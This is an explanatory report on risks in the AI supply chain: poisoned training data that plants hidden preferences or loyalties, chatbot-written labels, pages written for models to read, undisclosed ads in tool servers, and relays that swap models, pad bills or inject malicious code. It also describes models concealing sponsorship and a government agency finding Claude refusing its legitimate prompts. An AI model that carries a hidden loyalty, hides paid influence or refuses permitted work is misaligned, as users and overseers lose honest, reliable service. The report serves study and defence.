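Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested preferences closer to a commercial one. They had one model write short answers to everyday questions while favouring a chosen country, person or religion, then removed answers that referred to the favourite. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. GPT-4.1 trained this way named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests, and in 60% when another model had first paraphrased every answer. Screening flagged less than 6% of the examples, even when the screener was told exactly what to look for.

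Later work by Feng and colleagues disputes how well hidden these preferences were, reporting that people and models can often identify the favourite by reading the data. They agree with researchers who attribute the transfer between model families to visible traces of the preference. Some answers that Draganov's screener caught show what a trace might look like. In one, a pro-British model listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. A single phrase like this proves nothing, but British wording across thousands of answers would be a clue, so a buyer should compare whole datasets as well as checking individual examples.

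The amount of clean data mattered here, unlike in the experiments with 250 documents. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 slanted answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A possible reason is that clean text seldom contains a backdoor's cue, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor, while every ordinary answer weakens a general slant. If so, mixing suppliers would protect a buyer better against a general slant than against a backdoor.

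Asking the finished model direct questions can also help. This raised suspicion about every model with a simple preference for Reagan, but it also did so in 30% of tests on a clean model, and it worked much less well when the preference needed a cue. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one political figure and found that outside audits mostly missed the loyalty, while inspecting the training data revealed signs of it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and blocked the transfer of traits without harming the model's performance on its task. It also shows that transfer is hard to predict. When the training task was summarising text, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and one for giraffes not at all.

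### Labels that no human made

A labeller can act against a buyer's interests without wanting to influence the model. Firms pay people to write or judge examples because they want human judgement, but a labeller paid by the item earns more per hour by handing the work to a chatbot, a practice similar to model substitution.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up experiment the rate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste. Both experiments are old and used anonymous online workers, so the rates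 may not apply to the vetted specialists whom developers now hire. But those specialists have the same incentive to use a model, and chatbots have become much better at the work.

A bonus for quality would not solve the problem, because the machine-assisted summaries were good. They were also more alike, so the buyer got less of the variety it was paying for. Substitution can spoil tests as well as training. Suppose people agree with a model's verdicts 70% of the time, but 40% of the supposedly human labels come from that same model. The measured agreement will be 82%, and the buyer will overestimate the model's reliability.

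A buyer can examine written answers for signs that a program wrote them, but when the label is a choice between two answers, a person's click looks the same as a program's. The buyer can measure how long labellers took, plant questions with known answers and watch some of the work, but a chatbot may pass the planted questions more easily than a tired person would.

A supplier can also bias a dataset of honest labels by choosing which ones to deliver. Feng and colleagues repeated experiments in which researchers selected comparisons from an existing collection of preferences without altering any labels, and a model trained on the selection picked up a bias. A labelling firm with a reason to favour somebody, such as an owner that competes with the buyer, could therefore bias the data and still pass an audit of every item it delivered. To detect the selection, the buyer would need to see what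 the firm left out.

### Pages written for models to read

Publishers can influence a model without selling anything to its maker, because developers gather training text from the open web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text that outsiders add to web pages, such as readers' comments, would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages, replaced some with their own text in a simulation, and ran the pages through standard filters. They estimated that about 0.13% of all pages would enter the training set with the planted text intact. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Text in automatically placed advertisements would not reach the training set, because the software that extracts text from pages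 does not capture it.

Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models became more likely to complete sentences in that company's favour. Later training to follow instructions removed much of the bias. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Size had the opposite effect on the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted, so neither trend reliably predicts how the largest models would behave. The work shows that a company could bias a model through its training data, but it isn't evidence that any of these companies has tried to.

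An assistant that searches the web can pick up a publisher's claims much sooner, without being trained on them. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Pravda network, a group of some 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Because the sites seemed to have few human readers, some researchers argued that they were meant mainly for AI models, a practice the researchers called "LLM grooming".

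In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition of false claims than NewsGuard did. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to the network in 8%. They concluded that chatbots cited these sites mainly when better sources were scarce, which is known as a data void. The two studies' results probably differ partly because some of NewsGuard's questions invited the false claim.

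The two explanations are compatible, since a publisher may write for models on purpose and succeed only on subjects that nobody else covers. How often chatbots cite a site is evidence of its influence, but establishing the publisher's motive would require its plans, payments or instructions to staff. A deployer can still test whether a shortage of sources explains a particular answer by giving the assistant a reliable page on the same subject and asking again. If the assistant drops the doubtful source, the deployer can fix the problem by supplying better ones, but if the assistant keeps citing it, the deployer may have to block it.

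The same question arises in a milder form with hotels. A small hotel's own website may be the only detailed description of it, so an assistant that repeats the website's praise may have had no other source.

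## Advertising measured in public tool servers

In the experiments on instructions and tool descriptions, the researchers wrote the advertising themselves. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues searched public MCP servers for real ads in the results they return to AI agents. They found ads on few servers. The operator (the company or person running the server) had often added the ads itself, and fewer than one in ten ads carried a "sponsored" label.

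### How the researchers found the servers and the ads

No single directory lists every MCP server, so the researchers combined several sources. They identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and collected their published servers and software kits. They also searched public registries for packages with "mcp" in the name, tried likely addresses on hostnames from public certificate logs, crawled 41 directories of servers, and read configuration files on GitHub. This produced 332,130 endpoints, the web addresses at which a remote server might respond. On 12 November, 101,363 of them responded and listed what they offered without requiring a login.

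These open servers had almost 1.2 million tools in total. A tool may book a room, send a message or delete a file, so the researchers called only read-only tools, which look something up without changing anything. They counted a tool as read-only if the server declared it so or, if the server declared nothing, if the tool's name contained a suitable verb. They also avoided tools that involved private data and tools that recorded ad views or clicks, because a false click could cost an advertiser money.

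That left 463,551 tools. A language model wrote a request for each one, and the researchers managed to call 355,460, of which 214,186 returned a usable result. The results come from about 18% of the tools on open servers and exclude any tool that completes a purchase.

The researchers first searched for words and codes that suggest advertising, such as "sponsored" or the tag that Amazon uses to credit a referral. These matches are often wrong, since "ad" can refer to Microsoft's Active Directory and "sponsor" to the backer of a clinical trial. Language models then checked a sample of 14,558 servers against written rules. The sample included every server with strong signs of advertising and a random selection of the others.

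An item counted as an ad only if there was evidence of payment, such as a label, a recognisable affiliate link or a statement from the operator. This rule avoids treating every product listing as an ad, but it misses payments without such evidence. If hotels pay a booking site for a higher ranking and the site's tool returns ordinary links, the researchers would have counted those results as unpaid. Booking.com and Expedia both let payments affect their rankings, so the count could miss many paid travel results.

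### How common the ads are

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with any evidence of ads | 101,363 open endpoints | 579 (0.57%) |
| Servers that returned an ad when called | 79,892 servers with a usable result | 226 (0.28%) |
| Packages whose code adds ads | 122,656 packages | 52 (0.04%) |

Of the 579 servers, 495 declared advertising in their own descriptions, and 142 of those also returned ads when called. The researchers separately estimated that 496 of 87,958 servers (0.56%) return ads. This estimate is close to the figure in the first row but measures something different, and it is more than double the number of servers on which they confirmed an ad in a result. It relies on the judgement of one small model, GPT-5-mini.

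Packages are programs that users install and run on their own machines, and the researchers read the packages' code without running it. Besides the 52 packages that add ads by default, another 18 add them only if the deployer supplies its own advertising identifier. The deployer could then earn money from recommendations made to its own users.

The researchers could not examine the 159,724 endpoints that required credentials, which well outnumbered the open ones. If ads were equally common there, about 900 more servers would have them. The rate could be lower, because a service with paying customers has less need of advertising, or higher, because an operator that knows its users can sell better-targeted ads.

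The percentages also count every server equally, whether it has one user or a million, so they do not measure how likely a request is to return an ad. A few busy shopping tools could expose more people to ads than hundreds of little-used servers. Advertising is rare among the open servers that the researchers could test, but this is weak evidence of how often people see ads when they shop or book travel through an assistant.

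### Who places the ads

If a few ad networks supplied most of the ads, regulators or AI companies could deal with those networks instead of thousands of small operators. To find out where the ads came from, the researchers merged those that led to the same destination, which left 5,163. Operators had inserted 2,807 of them (54.4%), and 205 came from outside services or third-party content. The researchers could not determine who had inserted the other 2,151.

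Operators therefore placed 93% of the ads whose source is known. Their share of all ads is less certain because operators' own ads are the easiest to recognise, so the unknown group may include more from networks. Other evidence also suggests that networks place few ads. Only ten server descriptions referred to any of the 173 networks, and operators placed the ads in nearly all of the 52 packages.

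Most of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys through them. The researchers counted 2,954 affiliate ads on 97 servers and 197 sponsored items on nine servers. A sponsored item can push a better one down the list or off it. An affiliate link may be attached to a result the tool would have returned anyway, in which case the user may lose nothing.

But if only some hotels pay commission, the operator has a reason to favour them, as the adviser does in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. The researchers had no record of the results before operators added their links, so they could not tell whether commissions had changed what the tools recommended.

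### One link from tool result to merchant

Suppose a hotel tool returns a room at €150 a night with the link "operator.com/go/abc123". The model receives the hotel's name, the price and an address on the operator's own website. It recommends the room and copies the link into its answer.

When the traveller clicks, the operator's website looks up the code and redirects the browser to an affiliate network, adding an identifier that marks the operator as the source. The network records the visit and redirects the browser to a booking site. If the traveller books three nights and the site pays 5%, the operator earns €22.50. The model gets no information about these steps unless it opens the link, and the operator can change the code's destination at any time. Pouryousef and colleagues found this arrangement at wem3.ai, which puts links from the affiliate network Awin behind redirects on its own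 website.

Advertising supplied by an ad network can be more open. In an example from Lulu Ads, which sells advertising in tool results, a flight search returns an extra item labelled "Sponsored", with a line about flights from $412 and a link through Lulu's website. The label at least identifies the item to the model as an ad. The operator receives 70% of what the advertiser pays for a resulting sale or other agreed action.

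To study labels and links, the researchers used a larger set of 6,499 ads from the same 226 servers. In 64.9% of these ads, the link hid its destination. Redirects on the operator's own website made up 41.0% of all the links, and affiliate-network addresses that did not name the merchant made up 23.9%. The researchers worked only from the text of each link, because opening one could register as a click. An agent that opens a link to check it before recommending it could also register a click.

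Of the links, 2,707 contained a recognisable affiliate code, and half of those went straight to a merchant. A model could identify the shop from these direct links, but it would have to recognise the code to detect that the operator earned a commission.

### Ads that change with the request

The researchers also tested whether the ads depended on the user's question. They asked each of 171 tools that had returned ads about two topics, with two versions of each question. For 137 tools, the second version expressed an intention to buy ("buy X online"). For the other 34, it was a narrower question ("how does X work"). They repeated every request five times, 15 minutes apart, to see how much the ads varied by chance.

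The study compared two responses by dividing the number of ads they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two responses with ten ads each, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Repeating the same request gave an average score of 0.938, so the ads hardly varied by chance. On average, the score fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent changed. However, changing the topic had no effect for 45% of the tools, while 29% replaced almost all their ads.

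This is weaker evidence of targeting than it may seem. If a tool attaches an affiliate link to every result, questions that return different results will also return different ads, even if the operator has not tried to match ads to buyers. Narrowing the question reduced the score by 0.51, and adding an intention to buy reduced it by 0.38, although these were measured on different sets of tools. The experiment therefore detected no effect specific to purchase intent.

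Among 100 tools that answered both general and commercial questions, the type of question did not affect whether the ads were disclosed. The researchers also checked each ad for five pieces of information that US and EU advertising rules call for.

| Information given with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
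| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason the ad was selected | 5.5% |

No ad had all five, and 42.2% had none. The 9.3% labeling rate greatly understates how often operators admit to being paid, because about three times as many ads state the commercial relationship. But paid items that left no trace were not counted, so the share of all paid items with a label is probably below 9.3%.

### Why a label may not reach the user

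A label in a tool result, like the "Ad" badge on a booking site's listings, reaches a chat user only if the model repeats it. A model asked for the best of 12 rooms might describe one in two sentences and omit the label along with most other details, even without being instructed to hide it. The flight experiments showed that models instructed to favour a sponsor often conceal the sponsorship as well.

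Sponsorship labels can reach users, however. Lulu Ads reports that in all three runs of one test, the coding agent Claude Code mentioned the company's ad and called it sponsored. Three runs by a company that sells the ads are weak evidence, but there is little other evidence because Pouryousef and colleagues studied only what servers return, not what users read.

The software that connects the model to the server can also drop the advertising label. In the same test, Claude Code received a result containing structured data and a separate block of text, but passed only the structured data to the model. If an operator put its hotel listings in the structured data and the label in the text, the model would receive the listings without the label.

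Web ad blockers are little help. They compare addresses with lists of known advertising sites, and EasyList, a widely used list, matched only 292 of the 6,499 ad links (4.5%). Nearly half the links began on the operator's own website, and many others went directly to a merchant. Blocking those sites would also block their ordinary content. Even a perfect list would remove only the link, after the model had already read the ad and may have recommended the product.

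### A declaration attached to each ad

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a standard annotation for every paid item. It would label the item as sponsored, name the advertiser, and state the reason for the selection, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's software could display these details next to the item regardless of what the model wrote. A traveller might then see that the operator earns a commission on the €150 room and that the link leads to a particular booking site.

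The annotation would belong to an individual item, so the stated reason could change with the request. It would also work for ads that operators place themselves, which a standard limited to ad networks would miss. Lulu already offers something similar for its own ads, a labelled card that appears outside the model's text. Lulu says the card works in Claude and ChatGPT, but it found no evidence that several other assistants could display it.

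The weakness is that operators would declare their own ads. In a March 2026 post about existing annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledge that an untrusted server can provide false ones, for example by describing a tool that deletes files as read-only. Operators would also have a reason to leave ads undeclared, since most of the models in Wang's experiment chose a tool much less often when it carried a "Sponsored" label. A declaration that an item is paid would therefore usually be believable, but a missing declaration would be weak evidence that the item is unpaid.

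The researchers suggest that directories and assistants compare the declarations with the links in the same result. This would catch an operator that declared no commission but left its affiliate code in a link. It would not catch payment for a higher ranking if the links were ordinary. Directories and assistants could check an opaque redirect only by opening it.

The annotation could also give users too little information. If a hotel tool earns a commission on every room, every room will carry the same mark, and the traveller still won't know whether a larger commission moved one to the top. To compare the rooms, the traveller would need to know the amount of each commission, which the proposal does not include.

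Assistants would also have to display the annotations. MCP's maintainers report that no assistant lets users filter tools by the existing annotations. These describe tools, not individual results. A working group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is considering whether to extend them to results.

### How the major chatbots display ads

The largest chatbots avoid part of this problem because the company that sells the ads also controls the screen. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT still puts its labelled ads beneath the answer and does not show them to Plus and Pro subscribers. By August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that in November ChatGPT also began showing ads while users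 wait for an image, under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image."

Google places ads closer to the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* quotes the company as saying ads can appear "directly within or alongside" AI-generated responses, in sections marked "Sponsored". In the US, they now also appear with answers to follow-up questions. According to company documents that Qiu and Mei reviewed in May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot put ads below the answer with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

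These policies cover ads that the chatbot companies sell, whereas a tool's affiliate link enters the answer through the model. OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep such links out by controlling which tools they list. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit tools in the ChatGPT directory from serving ads, and Anthropic's directories exclude software that serves ads, sponsored content or paid product placements unless Anthropic gives written permission.

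The rules apply only to listed tools, but some assistants also let users connect an unlisted server by typing in its address. The rules also allow suppliers that hotels pay in other ways, such as Booking.com and Expedia, which both have apps in ChatGPT.

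## Resold model access measured against the official service

A relay resells access to a model and handles everything that passes between the model and the customer. In 2026, researchers tested several hundred relays, most of them free, and compared some of the paid ones with the model makers' own services. They found that many relays gave answers that differed from the official model's, a few had unexplained charges on their bills, and a few inserted malicious code. It is much harder to show that a relay swapped a model or inflated a bill on purpose.

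### Why customers use relays and what relays can gain

A relay gives a developer one account and one bill for models from several companies, often at a discount. It may also be the only practical way to buy a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's service directly. It studies "shadow APIs", resellers that get around such restrictions without disclosing where their own access comes from, and finds 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of these services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

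A relay can read and change the traffic despite encryption. It may buy access from another relay, which can do the same. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that the customer chooses only the first company in this chain. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check that would reveal such changes.

| What a relay can do | What it gains | What the customer can check |
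|---|---|---|
| Serve a cheaper model, always or for some requests | The difference in cost | Answers, against those of the official service |
| Report more tokens than it used | A larger payment | Token counts for identical requests |
| Keep the text it carries | Data to sell or train on, and any passwords in it | Almost nothing |
| Change code or a tool call | Control over what the customer's software does | The code or call, before running it |

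Resellers that charge per token can profit by substituting a cheaper model or inflating the token count. Keeping users' data leaves no trace in the answers, so none of the comparisons with official services could detect it.

### Twenty relays and two official models

In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu et al.) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service. They flagged a relay if its accuracy on either model differed from the official figure by more than chance would readily explain.

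The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. Two cheap relays answered only 41% and 42% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for the official model. But the researchers also flagged a relay that scored 93.6% with Astra when the official model scored 99.2%, so a flag can mean anything from a slight drop in accuracy to a very large one.

If price made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The sample was also not random, and Wu and colleagues enlarged it after seeing early results from four cheap relays. Cheap relays may well be worse on average, but the study does not establish this. Three cheap relays passed, and two relays that charged the official price did not.

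A relay that passed the test could still have been substituting models. Wu and colleagues measured how much substitution the test could detect by simulating relays that mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models. The test flagged every simulated relay in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied a quarter of the Astra answers, the test flagged only 4% of the relays. It flagged 78% when Luna supplied half.

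Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, 19 neither time, five only the first time and two only the second. Some of the seven changes were probably noise, since three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine percentage points. They did not test the official service against itself over the same interval, so nobody knows how many flags would change if every relay stayed the same.

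One change looks more likely to be real. A relay charging the official price matched Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Some of its answers treated the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX as future events, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This suggests that part of the traffic went to an older model. A customer who tested the relay only before signing up would have missed the change.

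### Other measurements of substitution

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three shadow APIs between September and December 2025. They used a fingerprinting program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the program identified a different model from the one being sold. It had wrongly flagged honest services in only 3% of controlled trials, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain so many mismatches.

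Some of the mismatches, however, do not look like attempts to save money. In four of the 11, the program identified a newer or larger model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In two others, services selling GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than one would expect from two such different models. The program may have named the wrong substitute, or the services may have used the substitute for only some requests.

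Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial relays with a similar method, but reported the share of answers that matched the advertised model. For GPT-5, the official service scored 97%. Of the nine relays that sold it, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The middling scores could come from relays that swap models for only some customers' requests, or from a setting that makes GPT-5 write a little differently.

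In all three studies, many of the relays tested differed from the official service. The failure rates can't be averaged, because the researchers chose different kinds of relay, tested different models and defined failure differently. None of the samples represents the whole market. Wu and colleagues, for example, excluded relays that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface.

### Why a different answer does not prove a swapped model

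A relay can lower a model's accuracy by adding a hidden instruction. While preparing their questions, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus got 6 of 40 right when told to decline questions it couldn't answer, and 20 right without that instruction. A relay that added a similar instruction to make the model more cautious would look much like one that had substituted a weaker model. One of the flagged relays that charged the official price seemed to wrap every request in instructions written for a coding assistant, which might explain its low score.

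Another relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. Its accuracy was normal on the questions it answered. The refusals might come from an overcautious filter. They still give customers a reason to complain, but they are not evidence of a cheaper model.

Stored answers and fallback models, both ordinary features of relays, can also make test results misleading. A stored answer can make a current model look out of date, and a fingerprinting program would report a fallback model as a mismatch even if the customer had agreed to it.

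Even two honest suppliers of the same model can give measurably different answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model, and its test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes the differences to the software that runs the model and to quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. Quantization makes honesty harder to judge, because the supplier serves the right model but may save money by making it slightly worse.

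A relay can also serve the right model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint on all three shadow APIs, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to cut costs.

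To prove deliberate substitution, an investigator would need evidence from inside the relay, such as its routing records or its bills from the model's maker. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service claims to sell one model but its fingerprint matches another, but they say a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent. A large accuracy gap that persists is still a good reason for customers to change supplier, whatever its cause.

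### Thousands of extra input tokens

Customers pay for the tokens they send as well as those they receive. In the second round, Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and the official services and compared the reported input token counts. For one Astra question, OpenAI counted 36 tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Five relays reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for at least one model.

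On the three relays, 4,224 of the tokens were "cached", meaning that the provider had recently processed the same text and charged less to reuse it. A relay that added a long system prompt to every request would be expected to produce a fixed block of cached text like this. It would have to pay for those tokens, so it would be passing on a real cost. But a relay that altered the count could produce the same figures, and the extra charge would be pure profit.

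Five of the six relays flagged for accuracy in both rounds also reported these large surpluses. This fits the idea that hidden instructions lowered their accuracy, though a relay that bills improperly may also supply inferior models.

At the six relays where Wu and colleagues could check account balances, the charge matched the reported tokens at the listed price, to the cent. One of the six, which they call R11, was also among the five with a large surplus, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. It is unknown whether the other four charged for theirs. Anyone who checked R11's bill by multiplying its reported tokens by its prices would have found nothing wrong.

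The cost of the surplus depends heavily on caching. R11 reported 4,418 tokens for the Astra question, or 4,382 more than OpenAI, of which 4,224 were cached and 158 were not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $1 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million ordinary ones. At those prices, the surplus on 1,000 requests costs

4.224 × $1 + 0.158 × $10 ≈ $5.80.

The table compares this with R11's own prices and with the largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens per Claude Opus 5 request. Anthropic's published prices imply that Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 if cached. The relay reported most of this surplus as cached, and the table assumes all of it was.

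| Extra input per request | Prices used | Cost per 1,000 requests, with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,382 tokens, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | $5.80 | $43.82 |
| 4,382 tokens, GPT-6 Astra | R11's | $0.87 | $6.57 |
| 59,500 tokens, Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's | $29.75 | $297.50 |

R11 advertised Astra at 15% of the official price, so its customers may still have saved money. With answers of about 133 tokens, the average for R11's Astra, 1,000 short questions would cost about $7.01 from OpenAI and $1.05 from R11 without the surplus. The surplus raises R11's charge to $1.92, cutting the discount from 85% to about 73%. The surplus would matter much less to a customer who sent long documents, because the extra tokens would be a small part of each request.

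Lin and colleagues found a more direct kind of overcharging. They used each relay's own published prices and token counts to calculate what it should have charged for GPT-4o. Eight of the ten relays charged that amount, but one charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. A hidden prompt cannot explain the extra charges, because the relay's token count would already include it. The cause could still be a billing error or an undisclosed fee.

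One of the eight relays that passed reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did for the same questions. It may have inflated the count or returned longer answers. Lin and colleagues checked bills against the relays' reported usage, so a bill could match an inflated count.

### Tool calls that the customer had forbidden

Software can tell a model not to call any tools. A deployer might do this while a traveller is still comparing rooms, so that the assistant cannot book one too early. Wu and colleagues sent requests with this restriction to relays that offered Opus, and four of the relays returned tool calls anyway, while the official services returned none. R11 returned 24 of the 30 calls.

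The calls were harmless because they named a dummy tool that did nothing, and the researchers did not run them. None appeared in the second round. A relay might have lost the restriction while converting the request between formats, or the service behind it might have ignored the setting. Either fault could still cause trouble for a deployer whose software assumes that a forbidden call will never arrive.

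R11 had one of the lowest Opus scores, a surplus that its customers paid for, and most of the forbidden calls. But Wu and colleagues observed these problems with different requests and partly in different rounds, so the observations do not establish a common cause.

### Why one study found malicious code and another did not

Wu and colleagues also looked for harmful additions to the relays' answers. They asked the relays for ordinary help with programming and software installation, then searched the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They reviewed every suspicious case by hand and found no confirmed tampering in 3,332 responses.

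Liu and colleagues had reported very different results in April 2026. They tested 28 paid routers, bought from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Malicious code inserted into a coding agent's work can give an outsider control of the developer's computer, and stolen credentials can expose a company's data or run up large bills in its name.

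The two studies examined different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues chose relays with public prices, individual accounts and payment by card or PayPal. The operators of these relays have paying customers they could lose, whereas the operator of a free router has to cover its costs some other way, possibly by selling stolen credentials. But free access cannot fully explain the tampering, which was about as common among the paid routers (1 in 28) as among the free ones (1 in 50), although a single paid case is too few for a reliable rate.

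The requests also differed. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless questions that contained no credentials, and did not run any tools or commands that came back. Liu and colleagues tested agents with working tools and planted credentials, which gave a malicious operator something to steal. A router that copies a password and returns the correct answer would pass every check that Wu and colleagues ran.

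Liu and colleagues found two routers that tampered only under certain conditions. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that the condition might be a particular tool, a keyword or the number of requests so far, so a researcher who sends a limited set of test requests may see only normal behaviour.

The absence of confirmed tampering among the 20 relays could also be partly luck. If 2.1% of all relays tampered, the same share as the nine of 428 routers, a random sample of 20 would include no tampering relays about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues calculate that confirmed tampering affects at most 0.09% of responses, but this assumes that each response is an independent trial. If a few relays tamper regularly and the rest never do, the number of relays sampled matters more than the number of responses, and 20 is a small sample.

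A router's customers can be at risk even if its operator is not malicious. Liu and colleagues also examined the risk when a router relies on a leaked key or a badly secured service. One leaked OpenAI key was used for 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. Weakly secured decoy services handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already in a mode that let it act autonomously, so a malicious service in the same position could have changed its commands, probably without anyone noticing.

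## Reported disputes and incidents

Tests of relays and tool servers could rarely establish why a supplier behaved as it did, but a lawsuit sometimes can, because it brings out emails, internal memos and sworn statements. The Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to exclude Anthropic's Claude models as a "supply chain risk" produced an unusually full record. The US military relied on the model, and the competing interest was Anthropic's own view of what Claude should not do, rather than a sponsor's money. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, describes Anthropic as the first US company to receive this label publicly.

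### What Anthropic could and could not control

Two courts have ruled on the dispute. The most detailed account of the facts is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon got these models through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors also built Claude into their own products.

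Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to follow certain values, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for military work was purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

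According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before approving. Anthropic's influence therefore came from training and contracts. By contrast, the owner of a tool server can change the server's results from one request to the next.

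### Refused prompts and a question about an operation

Two earlier incidents became part of the government's case. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, whose restrictions Anthropic had not adapted to the agency's work. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

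The documented harm was small, but the incident shows how a supplier's restriction can obstruct a legitimate customer. A limit meant for the general public also applied to experts who had good reasons for their questions. The CDC could explain this without questioning Anthropic's loyalties, and a better-suited version of the model fixed the problem.

In the other incident, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, who ran the contract negotiations, took the comment as questioning whether Claude should have been used in a military operation. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to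 it.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took the episode more seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred this use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Both courts' accounts are consistent with a customer losing confidence in a component even if the supplier does nothing to it. The comment reached the Pentagon through an intermediary, which may have made it harder to interpret.

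### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had been in Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon from the start. The policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

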